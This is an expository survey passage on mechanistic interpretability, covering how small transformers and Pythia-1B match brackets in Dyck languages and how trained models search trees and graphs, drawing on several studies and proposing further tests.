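A conventional program would keep track of this with a *stack*, a list that changes only at one end. Each opening bracket goes on top, and each closing bracket removes the top entry, which must have the same type. The depth is the number of entries, and the *stack top* is the bracket that has to close next:

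| Token read | `[` | `(` | `)` | `{` | `[` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack afterwards | `[` | `[(` | `[` | `[{` | `[{[` | `[{` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Legal closing bracket | `]` | `)` | `]` | `}` | `]` | `}` |

A transformer processes all positions in parallel, so it has to work out the top of the stack at each position from the tokens so far, instead of updating a stack token by token.

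### Depth first, then the opener

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, built a two-layer transformer by hand that can do this for any Dyck-(k, m):

1. **Finding the depth.** The first layer attends to all the tokens so far and computes the depth at each position.
2. **Finding the opener.** The second layer attends to the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth.

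After `[(){[]` the depth is 2. The opening brackets `(` and `{` both have depth 2, and the later one, `{`, is the stack top. The latest opening bracket at the current depth is always the stack top, because a new bracket can open at that depth only after the previous one has closed.

The construction represents each depth as an angle. The dot product of two directions is largest when their angles are equal, so brackets at the current depth can get the highest attention scores. Each position i in a string of n tokens also carries the number i/n, which lets the head favour later brackets. Trained models with this position encoding were nearly perfect on strings much longer than the training ones, while models with learned or sine-wave encodings did not generalise well.

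Yao and colleagues also built a transformer that implements repeated deletion. In each layer, every unmatched bracket attends to its nearest unmatched neighbour, and the two cancel if they form a pair. The construction takes m + 1 layers.

Trained networks had already shown something like the lookup in step 2. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer models with four heads per layer on strings of up to 50 brackets. They called a model's attention *compatible* with a stack if, at every relevant closing bracket, at least one second-layer head attended most strongly to the most recent unclosed opening bracket. With two bracket types and a start symbol, attention was perfectly compatible on strings of the lengths used in training.

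Without the start symbol, almost none of the attention was compatible, yet the model was still close to perfect at those lengths. But on strings of 76 to 100 brackets, it got only 14.5% completely right, compared with 93.3% for the model with the start symbol. Looking up the opener may therefore help a model handle longer strings, but a model can do well on strings of familiar lengths without it.

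### How matched pairs can cancel

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, worked out a very different way to find the stack top. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Write x(b) for the first layer's output at bracket b. When a closing bracket q looks back at b, the attention score is x(b)ᵀ KᵀQ x(q), where K and Q are again the head's own matrices. Let o be an opening bracket and c its partner, and let q and q′ be any two closing brackets inside at least one open pair. The *balance condition* is

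(x(o) − x(c))ᵀ KᵀQ (x(q) − x(q′)) = 0.

The condition requires the score of o minus the score of c to be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. If this difference is g, the opener always gets exp(g) times as much attention as its matching closer. The head can then write a vector w for the opener and −exp(g)·w for the closer, so their contributions cancel. The condition allows a huge variety of attention patterns because it does not restrict how much attention one pair gets compared with another.

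Even uniform attention (g = 0) satisfies it. After `[(){[]`, the `(` cancels with the `)`, and the second `[` cancels with the `]`. This leaves the sum of a vector for "`[` at depth 1" and a vector for "`{` at depth 2". Layer normalisation scales this sum back up, which removes the dilution from averaging over many tokens. The MLP uses the current depth, 2, to select the matching entry and predicts `}`.

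This network in effect deletes all the matched pairs in one step. It needs a causal mask and a start marker but no position encoding. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached more than 99% accuracy.

The cancellation is necessary for a model of this kind to work at every length. Suppose a matched pair leaves a small remainder, one hundredth the size of the signal from the unclosed `{`. More copies of the pair don't change which bracket must close next, but their remainders add up. After 10,000 pairs, the remainders are 100 times as large as the signal, and normalisation shrinks the signal to almost nothing. The model would then give nearly the same answer if the unclosed bracket were `(`. This argument resembles the pumping lemma from formal language theory, which also repeats part of a string.

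In a model that is nearly perfect on strings of length N, the remainder only has to be small in proportion to 1/N, so a model trained on short strings can be quite unbalanced. Wen and colleagues tested their models on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, and found that less balanced models tended to be less accurate. They then penalised models for changing their predictions when matched brackets were added in front of a string, which improved balance and accuracy on long strings. In models trained on unfinished strings, imbalance did not predict accuracy, but the penalty still helped.

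### What one component can reveal

Wen and colleagues call a method "myopic" if it examines individual parts of a network, such as one attention pattern or one weight matrix, without considering the rest. They also proved a theorem about single matrices. A large enough transformer with random weights can almost certainly be made to approximate any given smaller transformer by *pruning*, which sets some of the weights to zero.

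For any matrix in the large network and any two small transformers, there are two ways to prune the large network so that each pruned version approximates one of the small transformers and the matrix is the same in both. This is possible because the large network has more layers than it needs, so the matrix can be in a layer that just passes its input along. Someone who saw only that matrix could not tell which of the two small transformers the pruned network approximated.

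The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that training produces them. It also doesn't apply when a researcher changes the matrix and measures the effect on the output. A more practical warning comes from models that Wen and colleagues trained only to copy bracket strings. In one, a layer attended mainly to closing brackets. This pattern looks meaningful but doesn't explain the copying, which the model could do by passing each token along its own residual stream.

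The main experiments used Dyck-(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 brackets and two-layer models with one attention head per layer. Every model predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy. Most second-layer attention patterns did not pick out the stack top, and they differed between random seeds.

To measure this variation, the researchers took pairs of models and summed the squared differences between their attention weights on the string `[[[[]]]](((())))`. The average sum was 2.20 for models with a position encoding and 2.27 for models without one, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. The average would have been 0 if every model had attended only to the stack top.

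This measure probably makes the models look more different than their mechanisms are. Half of the rows in each pattern belong to opening brackets, where the model already has the type it needs and can attend to anything. The first layer also varied far less than the second. In other models, with two or three bracket types and a maximum depth of 4 or 8, first-layer attention was close to uniform, as expected if that layer computes depth. The models may therefore compute the first step the same way and differ only in how they use the result.

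The word "uninterpretable" in the title is also stronger than the findings justify. Wen and colleagues count a pattern as interpretable if it is stack-like, and they accept that researchers could still work out a full circuit for a particular model. A network that cancels matched pairs runs an understandable algorithm, but finding it would require examining the vectors that the head writes and the MLP that reads them, because the attention pattern does not show it.

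### Models that do attend to the stack top

Sharma and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result with two-layer, one-head models trained on sequences with 20 to 40 bracket types and maximum depths of 10 to 18. In the models with 64-dimensional vectors, the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on the stack top at the relevant positions, compared with less than 2% if attention had been uniform.

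They then blocked individual connections. On the harder versions of the task, preventing the second layer from attending to the stack top lowered accuracy by 0.967, from nearly perfect to almost zero. Blocking a randomly chosen connection lowered it by only 0.014. Both figures are for closing brackets at least ten positions after their openers.

The blocking experiment alone would not establish the lookup, because blocking the stack top would also remove the only source of the required bracket type in a model with uniform attention. But such a model also depends on the other tokens, whose contributions have to cancel. A head that puts 98% of its attention on one token leaves very little to cancel, so the attention pattern and the blocking experiment together make a strong case for the lookup.

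Activation patching supports this. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, then restored activations from the original string at the position making the prediction. Restoring them before second-layer attention did not help, which shows that the bracket type had not yet reached that position. Restoring them afterwards always corrected the answer, but that result was guaranteed because no later step reads from other positions.

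The lookup also appeared with most of the random seeds tried. A network trained from one additional seed was about as accurate, but its specialised attention was in the first layer. Attention in that layer has access only to tokens and positions, so this network can't be computing depth in one layer and using it to direct attention in the next. How it finds the right bracket is an open question.

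### Is depth used?

Sharma and colleagues also trained probes for depth and for the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. On ordinary strings, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. On longer strings, both fell to 0.18. They then removed the directions that the probes had found:

| What they removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
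| Depth directions (harder versions) | 0 |
| 2 distance directions | 0 |
| 2 random directions | −0.197 |
| 8 distance directions | −0.015 |
| 8 random directions | −0.485 |

The models may still use depth. The probes read from the final layer, after the lookup has happened. The algorithm by Yao and colleagues no longer uses depth at that point, so removing it there should have no effect.

To test whether these directions help to steer attention, Sharma and colleagues also removed them from the queries and keys, the vectors that a head compares to calculate attention scores. Attention to the stack top fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. This suggests that the second layer does use the information. However, they compared these drops with the weak effects of removing directions from the residual stream, not with the effect of removing random directions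 from the queries and keys. Removing 32 dimensions from a 64-dimensional model might disrupt attention whatever those dimensions encode.

A more direct test would edit the encoded depth between the two layers. After `[(){[]`, a researcher could replace the part of the activation that encodes depth 2 with one that encodes depth 1. If the model uses depth to find the opener, its attention should move from `{` to the first `[`, and its prediction should change from `}` to `]`.

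### What could explain the disagreement

The two sets of models share an outline but differ in nearly everything else:

| | Wen and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket types | 2 or 3 | 20 to 40 |
| Maximum depth | 4 or 8 | 10 to 18 |
| Length of training strings | Under 28 | 147 on average in the basic version |
| Position encoding | None or linear | Learned |
| Size of each vector | Mostly 50 | 16 to 64 |
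| Second-layer attention | Varies, mostly not stack-like | Almost entirely on the stack top |

The number of bracket types may matter most. In the cancelling construction, every combination of type and depth has its own direction, so the entries do not interfere. Dyck-(2, 4) needs 8 directions, which easily fit into 50 dimensions, but Dyck-(20, 10) needs 200, which do not fit into 64. A network could let the directions overlap, but looking up a single opener avoids the problem.

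The lookup should also have an advantage on long strings, because uniform attention dilutes the signal from each unclosed bracket. The construction by Wen and colleagues restores this weak signal by normalising it before adding it to the residual stream. Sharma and colleagues used models that normalise after the addition. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their construction does not generally work at every length with that arrangement, although the arrangement is less of an obstacle on short strings.

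Position encoding could also contribute. A head that has access only to types and depths can't distinguish the later of two openers at the same depth, so models without position information may have trouble using the lookup. Position encoding can't be the whole explanation, because models with a linear encoding also learned varied patterns.

These explanations are plausible but untested, since neither group varied one setting at a time across the whole range. They also do not fully explain why Ebrahimi and colleagues' models with a start symbol learned stack-like attention with only two bracket types, while those of Wen and colleagues, which also had a start marker, usually did not. Having four heads may have helped Ebrahimi and colleagues' models, because only one head had to point to the right bracket. A useful experiment would train one architecture on short Dyck-(2, 4) strings and then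 separately increase the number of types, the length and the depth.

### When a simplified copy misleads

The Dyck-(20, 10) models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) also seem to have learned the lookup. The first layer attended broadly, and the second attended to the latest unclosed bracket. The researchers asked whether a simplified description of the second layer would still predict the model's behavior on unfamiliar strings.

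They simplified the queries and keys either by keeping only the few directions that accounted for most of the variation, or by sorting the vectors into clusters and replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster. Substituting the simplified vectors for the originals gave them a *simplified copy* of the model, whose predictions they could compare with the original model's.

The test strings differed in their *structure*, the order of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. For example, `[]()` and `(){}` have the same structure. On structures from the training data, a copy with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy often disagreed with it. Someone who had checked the copy only on structures from the training data would have expected the original to generalise much worse than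 it did.

This seems to be because the strongest directions capture only coarse information. One of them mainly separates odd depths from even ones. When a copy with eight dimensions made a mistake, it often attended to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow, whose depth has the same parity as the correct one. The original made similar mistakes at shallow depths, so the copy explained some of the original's failures. But the original often handled depths of 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, where the copy did badly.

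Another simplification overstated the model's accuracy. Friedman and colleagues made a copy of the model whose second layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring token. The copy matched the original on new structures but slightly outperformed it on deeper strings, where the original was about 75% accurate. In some of these cases, the original gave the right bracket the most attention but gave too much to others. The description "the head attends to the stack top" is correct in such cases, but a reader relying on it would wrongly expect the model to answer correctly.

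The researchers repeated the first kind of simplification on four-layer models trained to continue Java code. The simplified copies matched the originals less well on other programming languages, particularly when predicting closing brackets or repeating an earlier name. The match was not clearly worse on more deeply nested Java, possibly because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

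### Bracket matching in Pythia-1B

Language models trained on ordinary text and code also learn to match brackets. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied this in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They gave it strings of brackets separated by spaces and scored its top prediction wherever the next token was a closing bracket.

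With four bracket types, the model was right only 59.5% of the time. This understates how well it tracks the brackets, because 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which were also legal at most of these positions. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first at 86% of positions, compared with 25% for guessing. The model still makes many more mistakes than the small models trained on brackets alone.

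The researchers identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs as a circuit with five stages:

1. The first layer's eight heads and MLP encode each token.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next few layers update a representation of the stack.
3. Five later heads read off which bracket type has to close.
4. One MLP converts that type into a closing bracket.
5. Three MLPs near the end adjust the final prediction.

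To test the second stage, the researchers fitted a 24-dimensional subspace that encodes whether each place in the stack is filled and by which type of bracket. Removing it from the components that write the stack lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that the model needs the information in that subspace, but weaker evidence that it stores a stack in exactly this form, because the researchers chose the form before fitting it. One way to test this would be to swap in the subspace's values from a string with a different stack and check whether the prediction changes to match.

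If the description is right, Pythia-1B keeps a list of all open brackets, as the cancelling construction does, and later heads read the required bracket type from it. The small models of Sharma and colleagues seem to attend back to a single opening bracket instead.

Two other results show how simple tests could have misled the researchers. Before any training, a probe on the model's third layer could already explain 86% of the variation in depth on strings with two bracket types. The distance to the latest unclosed opener was almost unreadable until the model learned it during training. Removing the first layer's eight heads one at a time also greatly understated their importance, because removing them all together did far more damage than the sum of the separate effects.

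The study mainly aimed to compare the circuit with the local learning coefficient, the measure of slack that Wang and Murfet used for bracket classifiers. On bracket strings, components whose removal had the largest effect also tended to have higher estimated coefficients, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural contexts, the correlation was only 0.16. Removing the stack subspace still lowered accuracy there from 83.6% to 58.2%, but this test covered only 177 closing brackets. Ji and colleagues identified the circuit on artificial strings, so it may be only part of how the model matches brackets in real code.

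## Searching trees and graphs

A model can close a bracket by finding one earlier token, but to choose the first step of a route it may have to follow a whole chain of links, because the right choice can depend on a link close to the goal. A transformer must do this within a fixed number of layers before it outputs the next node. Researchers have described two ways small transformers do it. One model works backward from the goal, and another builds up a set of reachable nodes around every node at once.

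### Climbing back from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find paths in 16-node trees. In a tree, links lead down from a root, and every other node has exactly one parent. The input lists the tree's links, then the goal, which is always a *leaf* (a node with no children), and then the root. The model writes out the path from root to goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 random trees, it got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

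A tree with ten nodes is enough to show each part of the proposed mechanism:

```
A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I
A → P
```

The root is A and the goal is I, so the model has to output B next. It has four ways of working towards this answer:

1. **Joining the links.** The head in the first layer copies the start of each link to the position of its end. In the link H→I, the position of I then records both nodes. The same head copies the goal to the final position, where the model makes its prediction.
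2. **Climbing.** In the second layer, the head at the final position finds the link that ends in I and copies its start, H. The third layer finds the link that ends in H and copies G. Each layer climbs one level, a procedure that Brinkmann and colleagues call *backward chaining*.
3. **Storing partial paths.** Six layers can climb only five links, from I to D. But the same heads also climb from other nodes at spare positions, such as commas, which the researchers call *register tokens*. The final position can then copy a partial path from one of these and skip several levels.
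4. **Looking one step ahead.** The heads in the last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own.

If one register token happens to start from F, an idealised version of the search goes like this:

| After layer | Final position has reached | Register token has reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | F |
| 2 | H | E |
| 3 | G | D |
| 4 | F | C |
| 5 | C, copied from the register token | |
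| 6 | B | |

This depends partly on luck, because the register tokens get their starting nodes before the model processes the goal. For example, one position usually starts from node 6, unless that node is a leaf or has not appeared yet.

The one-step lookahead works by adding and subtracting points. The last two heads ignore links that leave the current node. Every other link raises the score of its start node and lowers the score of its end node, and nodes already on the path lose points too. If each link is worth one point, B gains a point from B→C, the nodes C to H each gain one and lose one, I loses one, and P stays at zero. B therefore has the highest score without any search. If P had a child, P would also gain a point and tie with B.

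### The evidence for climbing

Brinkmann and colleagues identified the joining and the first step of the climb from the weights of the first two layers. MLPs make the same calculation intractable in later layers, so the team tested those by causal scrubbing. They predicted that the head in layer n writes the node n − 1 links above the goal, then swapped each head's output between trees that had the same node at that height. On paths of up to five links, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. They defined 0% as the performance of a model that gives every token the same probability, which is harder to beat than the shuffled answers Redwood Research used for its bracket checker. They swapped only the outputs of attention heads, so we learn little about the MLPs.

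On longer paths, the first four layers still behaved as predicted, but swapping the outputs of the last two made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. Climbing one level per layer therefore does not accurately describe those two heads. In a further test, the researchers left unchanged whatever these heads read from register tokens and from the ends of links, and the model kept most of its performance on paths of every length. The full account predicts this result, but the test is weaker because it does not check what the unswapped parts contain.

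Separate evidence suggests that the model stores partial paths at the register tokens. Replacing the activations at these tokens with ones from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that. A probe could read the expected partial paths from these positions with an F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) of about 93%. These results show that the model needs the register tokens on long paths and that they contain the right information. A more direct test of whether the model uses the partial paths would be to insert a chosen one and check whether the prediction changes to match.

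Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only one trained model in detail, and only on inputs that list the links from the leaves up to the root, so their account may not apply more widely. They shuffled the links during training, and their preliminary observations suggest that the model uses similar mechanisms for other orders, but with different register tokens.

### Growing sets of reachable nodes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) studied *directed acyclic graphs*, whose links have a direction and never form a loop. A node can have several parents, unlike in a tree. The model read the links, a start and a goal, and output only the next node on a path from the start to the goal. It had six layers with one head each and no causal mask, and the graphs had up to 41 nodes.

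In the algorithm that Saparov and colleagues propose, called *path merging*, the position of each node stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it. In each layer, a node's position copies the set of a node at the boundary of its own set and adds it. If A's set extends as far as C, and C's set extends two links further, A's set now extends to E. The distance covered can therefore double in every layer. (The search can equally run backwards, with each position storing the nodes that lead to it.)

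On the eight-link path from A to I, with links joined in the first layer in both cases, the algorithms progress as follows:

| After layer | Climbing from I has reached | A's set extends to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | B |
| 2 | H | C |
| 3 | G | E |
| 4 | F | I |
| 8 | B | |

Without register tokens, the model needs eight layers to climb to B. With path merging, A's set includes the goal, I, after four layers, but the model still has to identify B as the child of A whose own set contains I.

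The length of the path does not determine how hard the choice is. Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by the *lookahead*, defined as

lookahead = min(length of the path to the goal, length of the longest other path from the start),

where the other paths share only the start with the correct one. In the ten-node tree the path has eight links, but the lookahead is 1, because a model only has to notice that P is a dead end. If P began a second chain of eight links, the lookahead would be 8.

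### Reconstructing the algorithm one input at a time

To look for path merging, Saparov and colleagues traced which attention weights mattered on each input:

1. They ran the model and recorded its activations, attention weights and output.
2. In the last layer, they changed each of the final token's attention weights to zero, or to the largest weight in its row. They marked a weight as important if either change lowered the score of the model's prediction by more than 0.4.
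3. They did the same in earlier layers. There, a weight also counted as important if changing it sufficiently altered an important weight in the last layer.
4. For each important weight, they replaced node names and removed position information one item at a time, to find out which items the attention depended on.
5. Starting from the first layer, they accepted a weight as explained only if earlier explained steps had already brought the information it needed to the right positions. They dropped any step that did not lead to the output.

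Two more parameters, set to 20 and 10, controlled how large a change had to be to count in steps 3 and 4. Saparov and colleagues then kept the operations that merged paths or copied from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. An input counted as explained if an unbroken chain of merges connected every node on the correct path to the final prediction.

They applied the method to 2,000 new inputs, 100 for each lookahead. In models that had learned to search, path merging explained almost all of these inputs. The method did not find path merging in an untrained network, so it does not detect it in every network.

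Many of the merges were not *maximal*, meaning the model combined sets smaller than the largest available in that layer. Training did little to encourage larger merges, since six layers of perfect doubling would reach further than any graph in the training data requires. Non-maximal merging also fits the finding that a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could generalise to 13 and 14 but no further, whereas perfect doubling would have reached 16.

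The method shows that a chain of merges exists, but not that the chain alone is enough to produce the answer. It also discards steps that fit neither category, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use other algorithms or rules of thumb at the same time. An untrained network is a fairly easy control. A network known to search differently, such as one compiled to work backward from the goal, would be a harder one.

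### Do the accounts conflict?

The two groups studied different problems with different tests:

| | Brinkmann and colleagues | Saparov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Trees with 16 nodes | Acyclic graphs with up to 41 nodes |
| Output | The whole path, node by node | The next node |
| Attention | Causal mask | No mask |
| Partial results | At the final position and register tokens | At every node's position |
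| Main test | Swapping head outputs between trees | Tracing attention on single inputs |

Some of these differences probably explain the different mechanisms. Every node in a tree has one parent, so climbing never involves a choice. In a graph with several parents per node, a climb would branch, and storing sets avoids having to pick a branch. The mask also matters because the positions that hold the links in Brinkmann and colleagues' model come before the goal and can't attend to it, so most of the goal-directed work has to happen at the end of the input. Without a mask, every position can contribute to that work.

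The accounts also overlap. Register tokens let the tree model build partial paths in parallel and join them, which is a limited form of path merging. Saparov and colleagues accept merges that are not maximal, so their method might also classify a plain climb as path merging, because each step adds one link to a longer path. When their method attributes an input to path merging, the model could therefore be doing anything from adding one link per layer to doubling the path length at each layer.

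Plain climbing cannot explain their model's performance, though. The model was nearly perfect at lookaheads of up to 20, but a six-layer climb covers only five links, or about ten if a second search from the start node meets it. The sets must therefore grow by more than one link per layer. Applying each group's test to the other group's model would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the tests.

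Other models seem to find paths differently. According to *Spectral Journey* (2025), transformers trained to find shortest paths use the distances between the vectors that represent links. Models trained to find any path use distances between node vectors instead, possibly because the input describes the graph differently. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume by default that a new path-finding model uses climbing or path merging.

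### Which graphs teach a model to search

Random graphs are poor training data for search. Saparov and colleagues first generated graphs by giving each node between one and four randomly chosen parents. The lookahead in these graphs was usually 1 or 2, and larger values were exponentially rarer. A model trained on 883 million of these examples had low accuracy even at a lookahead of 5, which occurred in its training data.

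They then designed a *balanced distribution*, in which every lookahead is equally common. To make a graph with a lookahead of L, they:

- connect the start to the goal with a chain of L links;
- add other chains of L or L + 1 links that leave the start and lead elsewhere;
- attach a chain that leads into the start, so that a model cannot recognise the start as the only node without parents;
- add more nodes with up to three parents and three children, favouring nodes that already have many links;
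- shuffle the names of the nodes.

Each step removes a possible shortcut. With only the first two steps, for example, every node except the start would have exactly one parent. The model trained on this distribution was nearly perfect on all the test graphs, including the random ones.

The trees Brinkmann and colleagues used have the weakness that the balanced distribution was meant to remove. A long path uses up most of the 16 nodes and leaves few for side branches, so looking one step ahead is often enough. Their model learned this one-step rule for the cases its climb could not reach.

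A model can also fail to learn search because its training graphs are too hard. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* studies simplified transformers that decide whether two nodes are connected. With L layers, such a model can handle graphs in which connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ links apart. One-layer models learned the proper algorithm when the largest distance in the training graphs was three. They struggled to learn it when the largest distance was two, and when it was four, they began to rely on a rule of thumb for the graphs beyond their limit. Useful training data therefore needs examples at the limit of what the model can handle but few beyond it.

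### Why models fail on star graphs

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a *path-star graph*, in which several arms of equal length leave a central start node and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model has to write out that arm from start to goal. The task looks trivial, because each node on the arm has one parent and following the parents back from the goal gives the path.

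Transformers nevertheless failed on new graphs of the same size as the training ones, and so did Mamba, a different type of network. The cause is the standard training method, *teacher forcing*, in which a model predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it. Once the model has seen the first node of the correct arm, it can predict each later node by following the only outgoing link. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

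Only the first node after the start requires any search, and the cheat leaves the model very little to learn that search from. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracks what the model learns during training. The model first learned to output the start, then the goal, which always came at the same place in the answer, and then the nodes in between. Its accuracy on the first node after the start stayed at chance on new graphs, even as it memorised that node for the training graphs. When the trained model writes a whole path, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end without error, so with five arms it is right 20% of the time.

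*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that once a model has perfected the cheat, finding the right arm is at least as hard as learning full parity. Transformers can express a solution, but according to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (March 2025), it was still unknown whether standard training could find one. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (October 2025) again reported accuracy no better than chance across several graph sizes.

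Changing the training target can help. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success with a method in which the model predicts several tokens at once without seeing the earlier ones, which makes the cheat impossible. Saparov and colleagues also trained a model on star graphs, but only to predict the next node, and it did reasonably well even on their balanced graphs.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model on whole paths with ordinary next-token prediction, and it still learned to search. This is probably because random trees branch in many places and have paths of many lengths. Some choices require searching only one or two links, so the model can learn those first, and later nodes on the path often require a choice too. In a star graph with long arms of equal length, the only choice is at the center, and it requires a long search. Researchers choosing a search task for interpretability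 should therefore check accuracy at each branching point, because a model that never searches could still have high average accuracy over all tokens.

### The 2024 forecast about scale

In December 2024, Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not learn to search with standard training, however large. They trained eight-layer models on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random seeds for each size. As the graphs grew, the share of models that learned the task fell almost to zero. Larger models reached an early plateau sooner but did not reliably need fewer examples to get past it.

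Letting the models write out intermediate steps did not solve the problem. In one version, the model had to continue a *depth-first search*, which follows one branch until it ends and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough at every size tested, but training still became harder on larger graphs. Bigger models learned this version from fewer examples but used more computation overall. The researchers added that much larger models, other architectures or a gradual curriculum might lead to different results.

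This has not held up well as a forecast about language models, mainly because training changed. Developers now routinely train models to reason in writing before they answer. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) describes this reasoning as a crucial part of the process. A model that reasons this way can try a route and go back if it fails, so it doesn't have to finish the search before writing its first token. The narrower experimental result still stands. Small transformers trained from random weights to search in a single pass become harder to train as the graphs grow.

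### Proofs about depth and training

Recent theory explains how written steps can replace layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of tree task with a one-layer transformer. The model needs only one head to write the path from goal to root. At each step, the head finds the link that ends at the current node and outputs the node where that link starts. Brinkmann and colleagues' model performs the same lookup once per layer.

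The one-layer model writes the path from root to goal by first writing it backwards and then reversing it. One head finds the next node, while the other tracks the stage and switches direction at the root. For the path from A to I, the model writes about 16 nodes instead of using eight or nine layers. Yang, Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds this solution and that it works on new trees. Their input already represents each link as a single joined vector, so the model does not need the first layer of the climbing mechanism.

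*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that without that joining step, one layer is very inefficient at depth-first search. A graph with N nodes can have on the order of N² links. When each link's start and end are in separate tokens, a single layer cannot look up only the link it needs, because the position that holds the end has no record of the start. The layer has to send information about all the links to the final position, so the capacity of its heads must grow in proportion to N², similar to the limit on the most-frequent-token task. With a second layer, a capacity proportional to N log N is enough.

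In their two-layer construction, the first layer joins the links and the second has two heads. The forward head gives points to every child of the current node and takes them away from nodes already visited. The backtracking head gives fewer points to the node from which the search arrived. Suppose the search in the ten-node tree goes to P first. P has no children, so the backtracking head determines the next step and the search returns to A. There the points for P cancel, and the forward head selects B.

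Ma and Sojoudi also proved that these two heads can learn what to attend to through training. They trained on one graph shape with its nodes renamed in every possible way, and the trained model works for every graph of the same size. During training, the forward signal grows faster than the backtracking signal, so the model learns to prefer an unvisited child whenever there is one. The proof covers only the second layer's attention, because the first layer and the values the heads copy are fixed in advance.

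With more layers and no causal mask, such a model can also look further ahead before each move. Ma and Sojoudi constructed transformers with k layers that can determine whether a child leads to the goal on a path of up to 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ links. Six layers therefore cover nine links, enough for the path from A to I, whereas a plain climb covers five. The construction shows that a transformer can use doubling, but they did not prove that training produces it.

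In *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026) built transformers by hand that run depth-first search and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm with at most two layers and written steps. They also connected trees to the bracket tasks, since a depth-first walk produces a balanced string if we write `(` for each step down the tree and `)` for each step back up. They built transformers that measure how much a tree branches, both from the tree and from its bracket string. Although the two notations contain the same information, adapting a construction from one to the other required changes to the mechanism or the number of layers.

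### A search that measures distance instead

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) examines a *graph neural network* whose perfect test results did not reveal that it used an unexpected mechanism. This kind of network gives each node of a graph its own vector and repeatedly updates it from the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The network had to calculate each node's shortest distance from a source and decide which nodes can be reached within two steps. A programmer would normally do the second task by *breadth-first search*, exploring all neighbours first, then all of their neighbours.

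The training graphs had up to six nodes, and most of the test graphs were far larger, with up to 200. The network classified every node in the test set correctly. To see how, the researchers used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection between neurons. They found a circuit with 11 of the network's 18,432 connections, nearly all of which belonged to the distance calculation. The score for "reachable" was simply

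score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × internal distance.

The network gives every node except the source an initial distance of 1,000. A node's score is positive when its internal distance is below about 9. A node that the search never reaches keeps a very large distance, so its score is negative.

On its own, the circuit classified 98.3% of nodes correctly. Without it, accuracy fell to 82%, the same accuracy as labeling every node reachable. This is good evidence that the network has no separate breadth-first search. He, Jenne and colleagues call the rule a shortcut that went undetected even with a large test set of unfamiliar graphs.

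The rule is sensible, since a node is reachable exactly when its distance is finite. But the cutoff is fixed, so a reachable node with an internal distance above 9 should be classified as unreachable. Test graphs with much longer links might expose this shortcut. The test is obvious from the formula, but someone who knew only that the network had learned breadth-first search would have no reason to vary the link lengths.

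### Can one vector hold several paths?

A model that writes out its search has to commit to one node at a time. Coconut, a method from Hao and colleagues, avoids this by feeding the model's final vector at one step back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. This vector, called a *continuous thought*, could in principle hold several unfinished paths at once, which is called *superposition*. In the ten-node tree, the first thought could combine B and P, and the second could add C.

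*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) gives a two-layer construction that works like this and compares it with trained models. After i steps, the thought was more similar to the vectors of nodes within i links of the start than to those of more distant nodes. It was most similar to the vectors of nodes at the frontier of the search. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers a theoretical reason training might produce this pattern. The attention scores stay bounded, so several plausible continuations get comparable weights instead of one getting all the weight.

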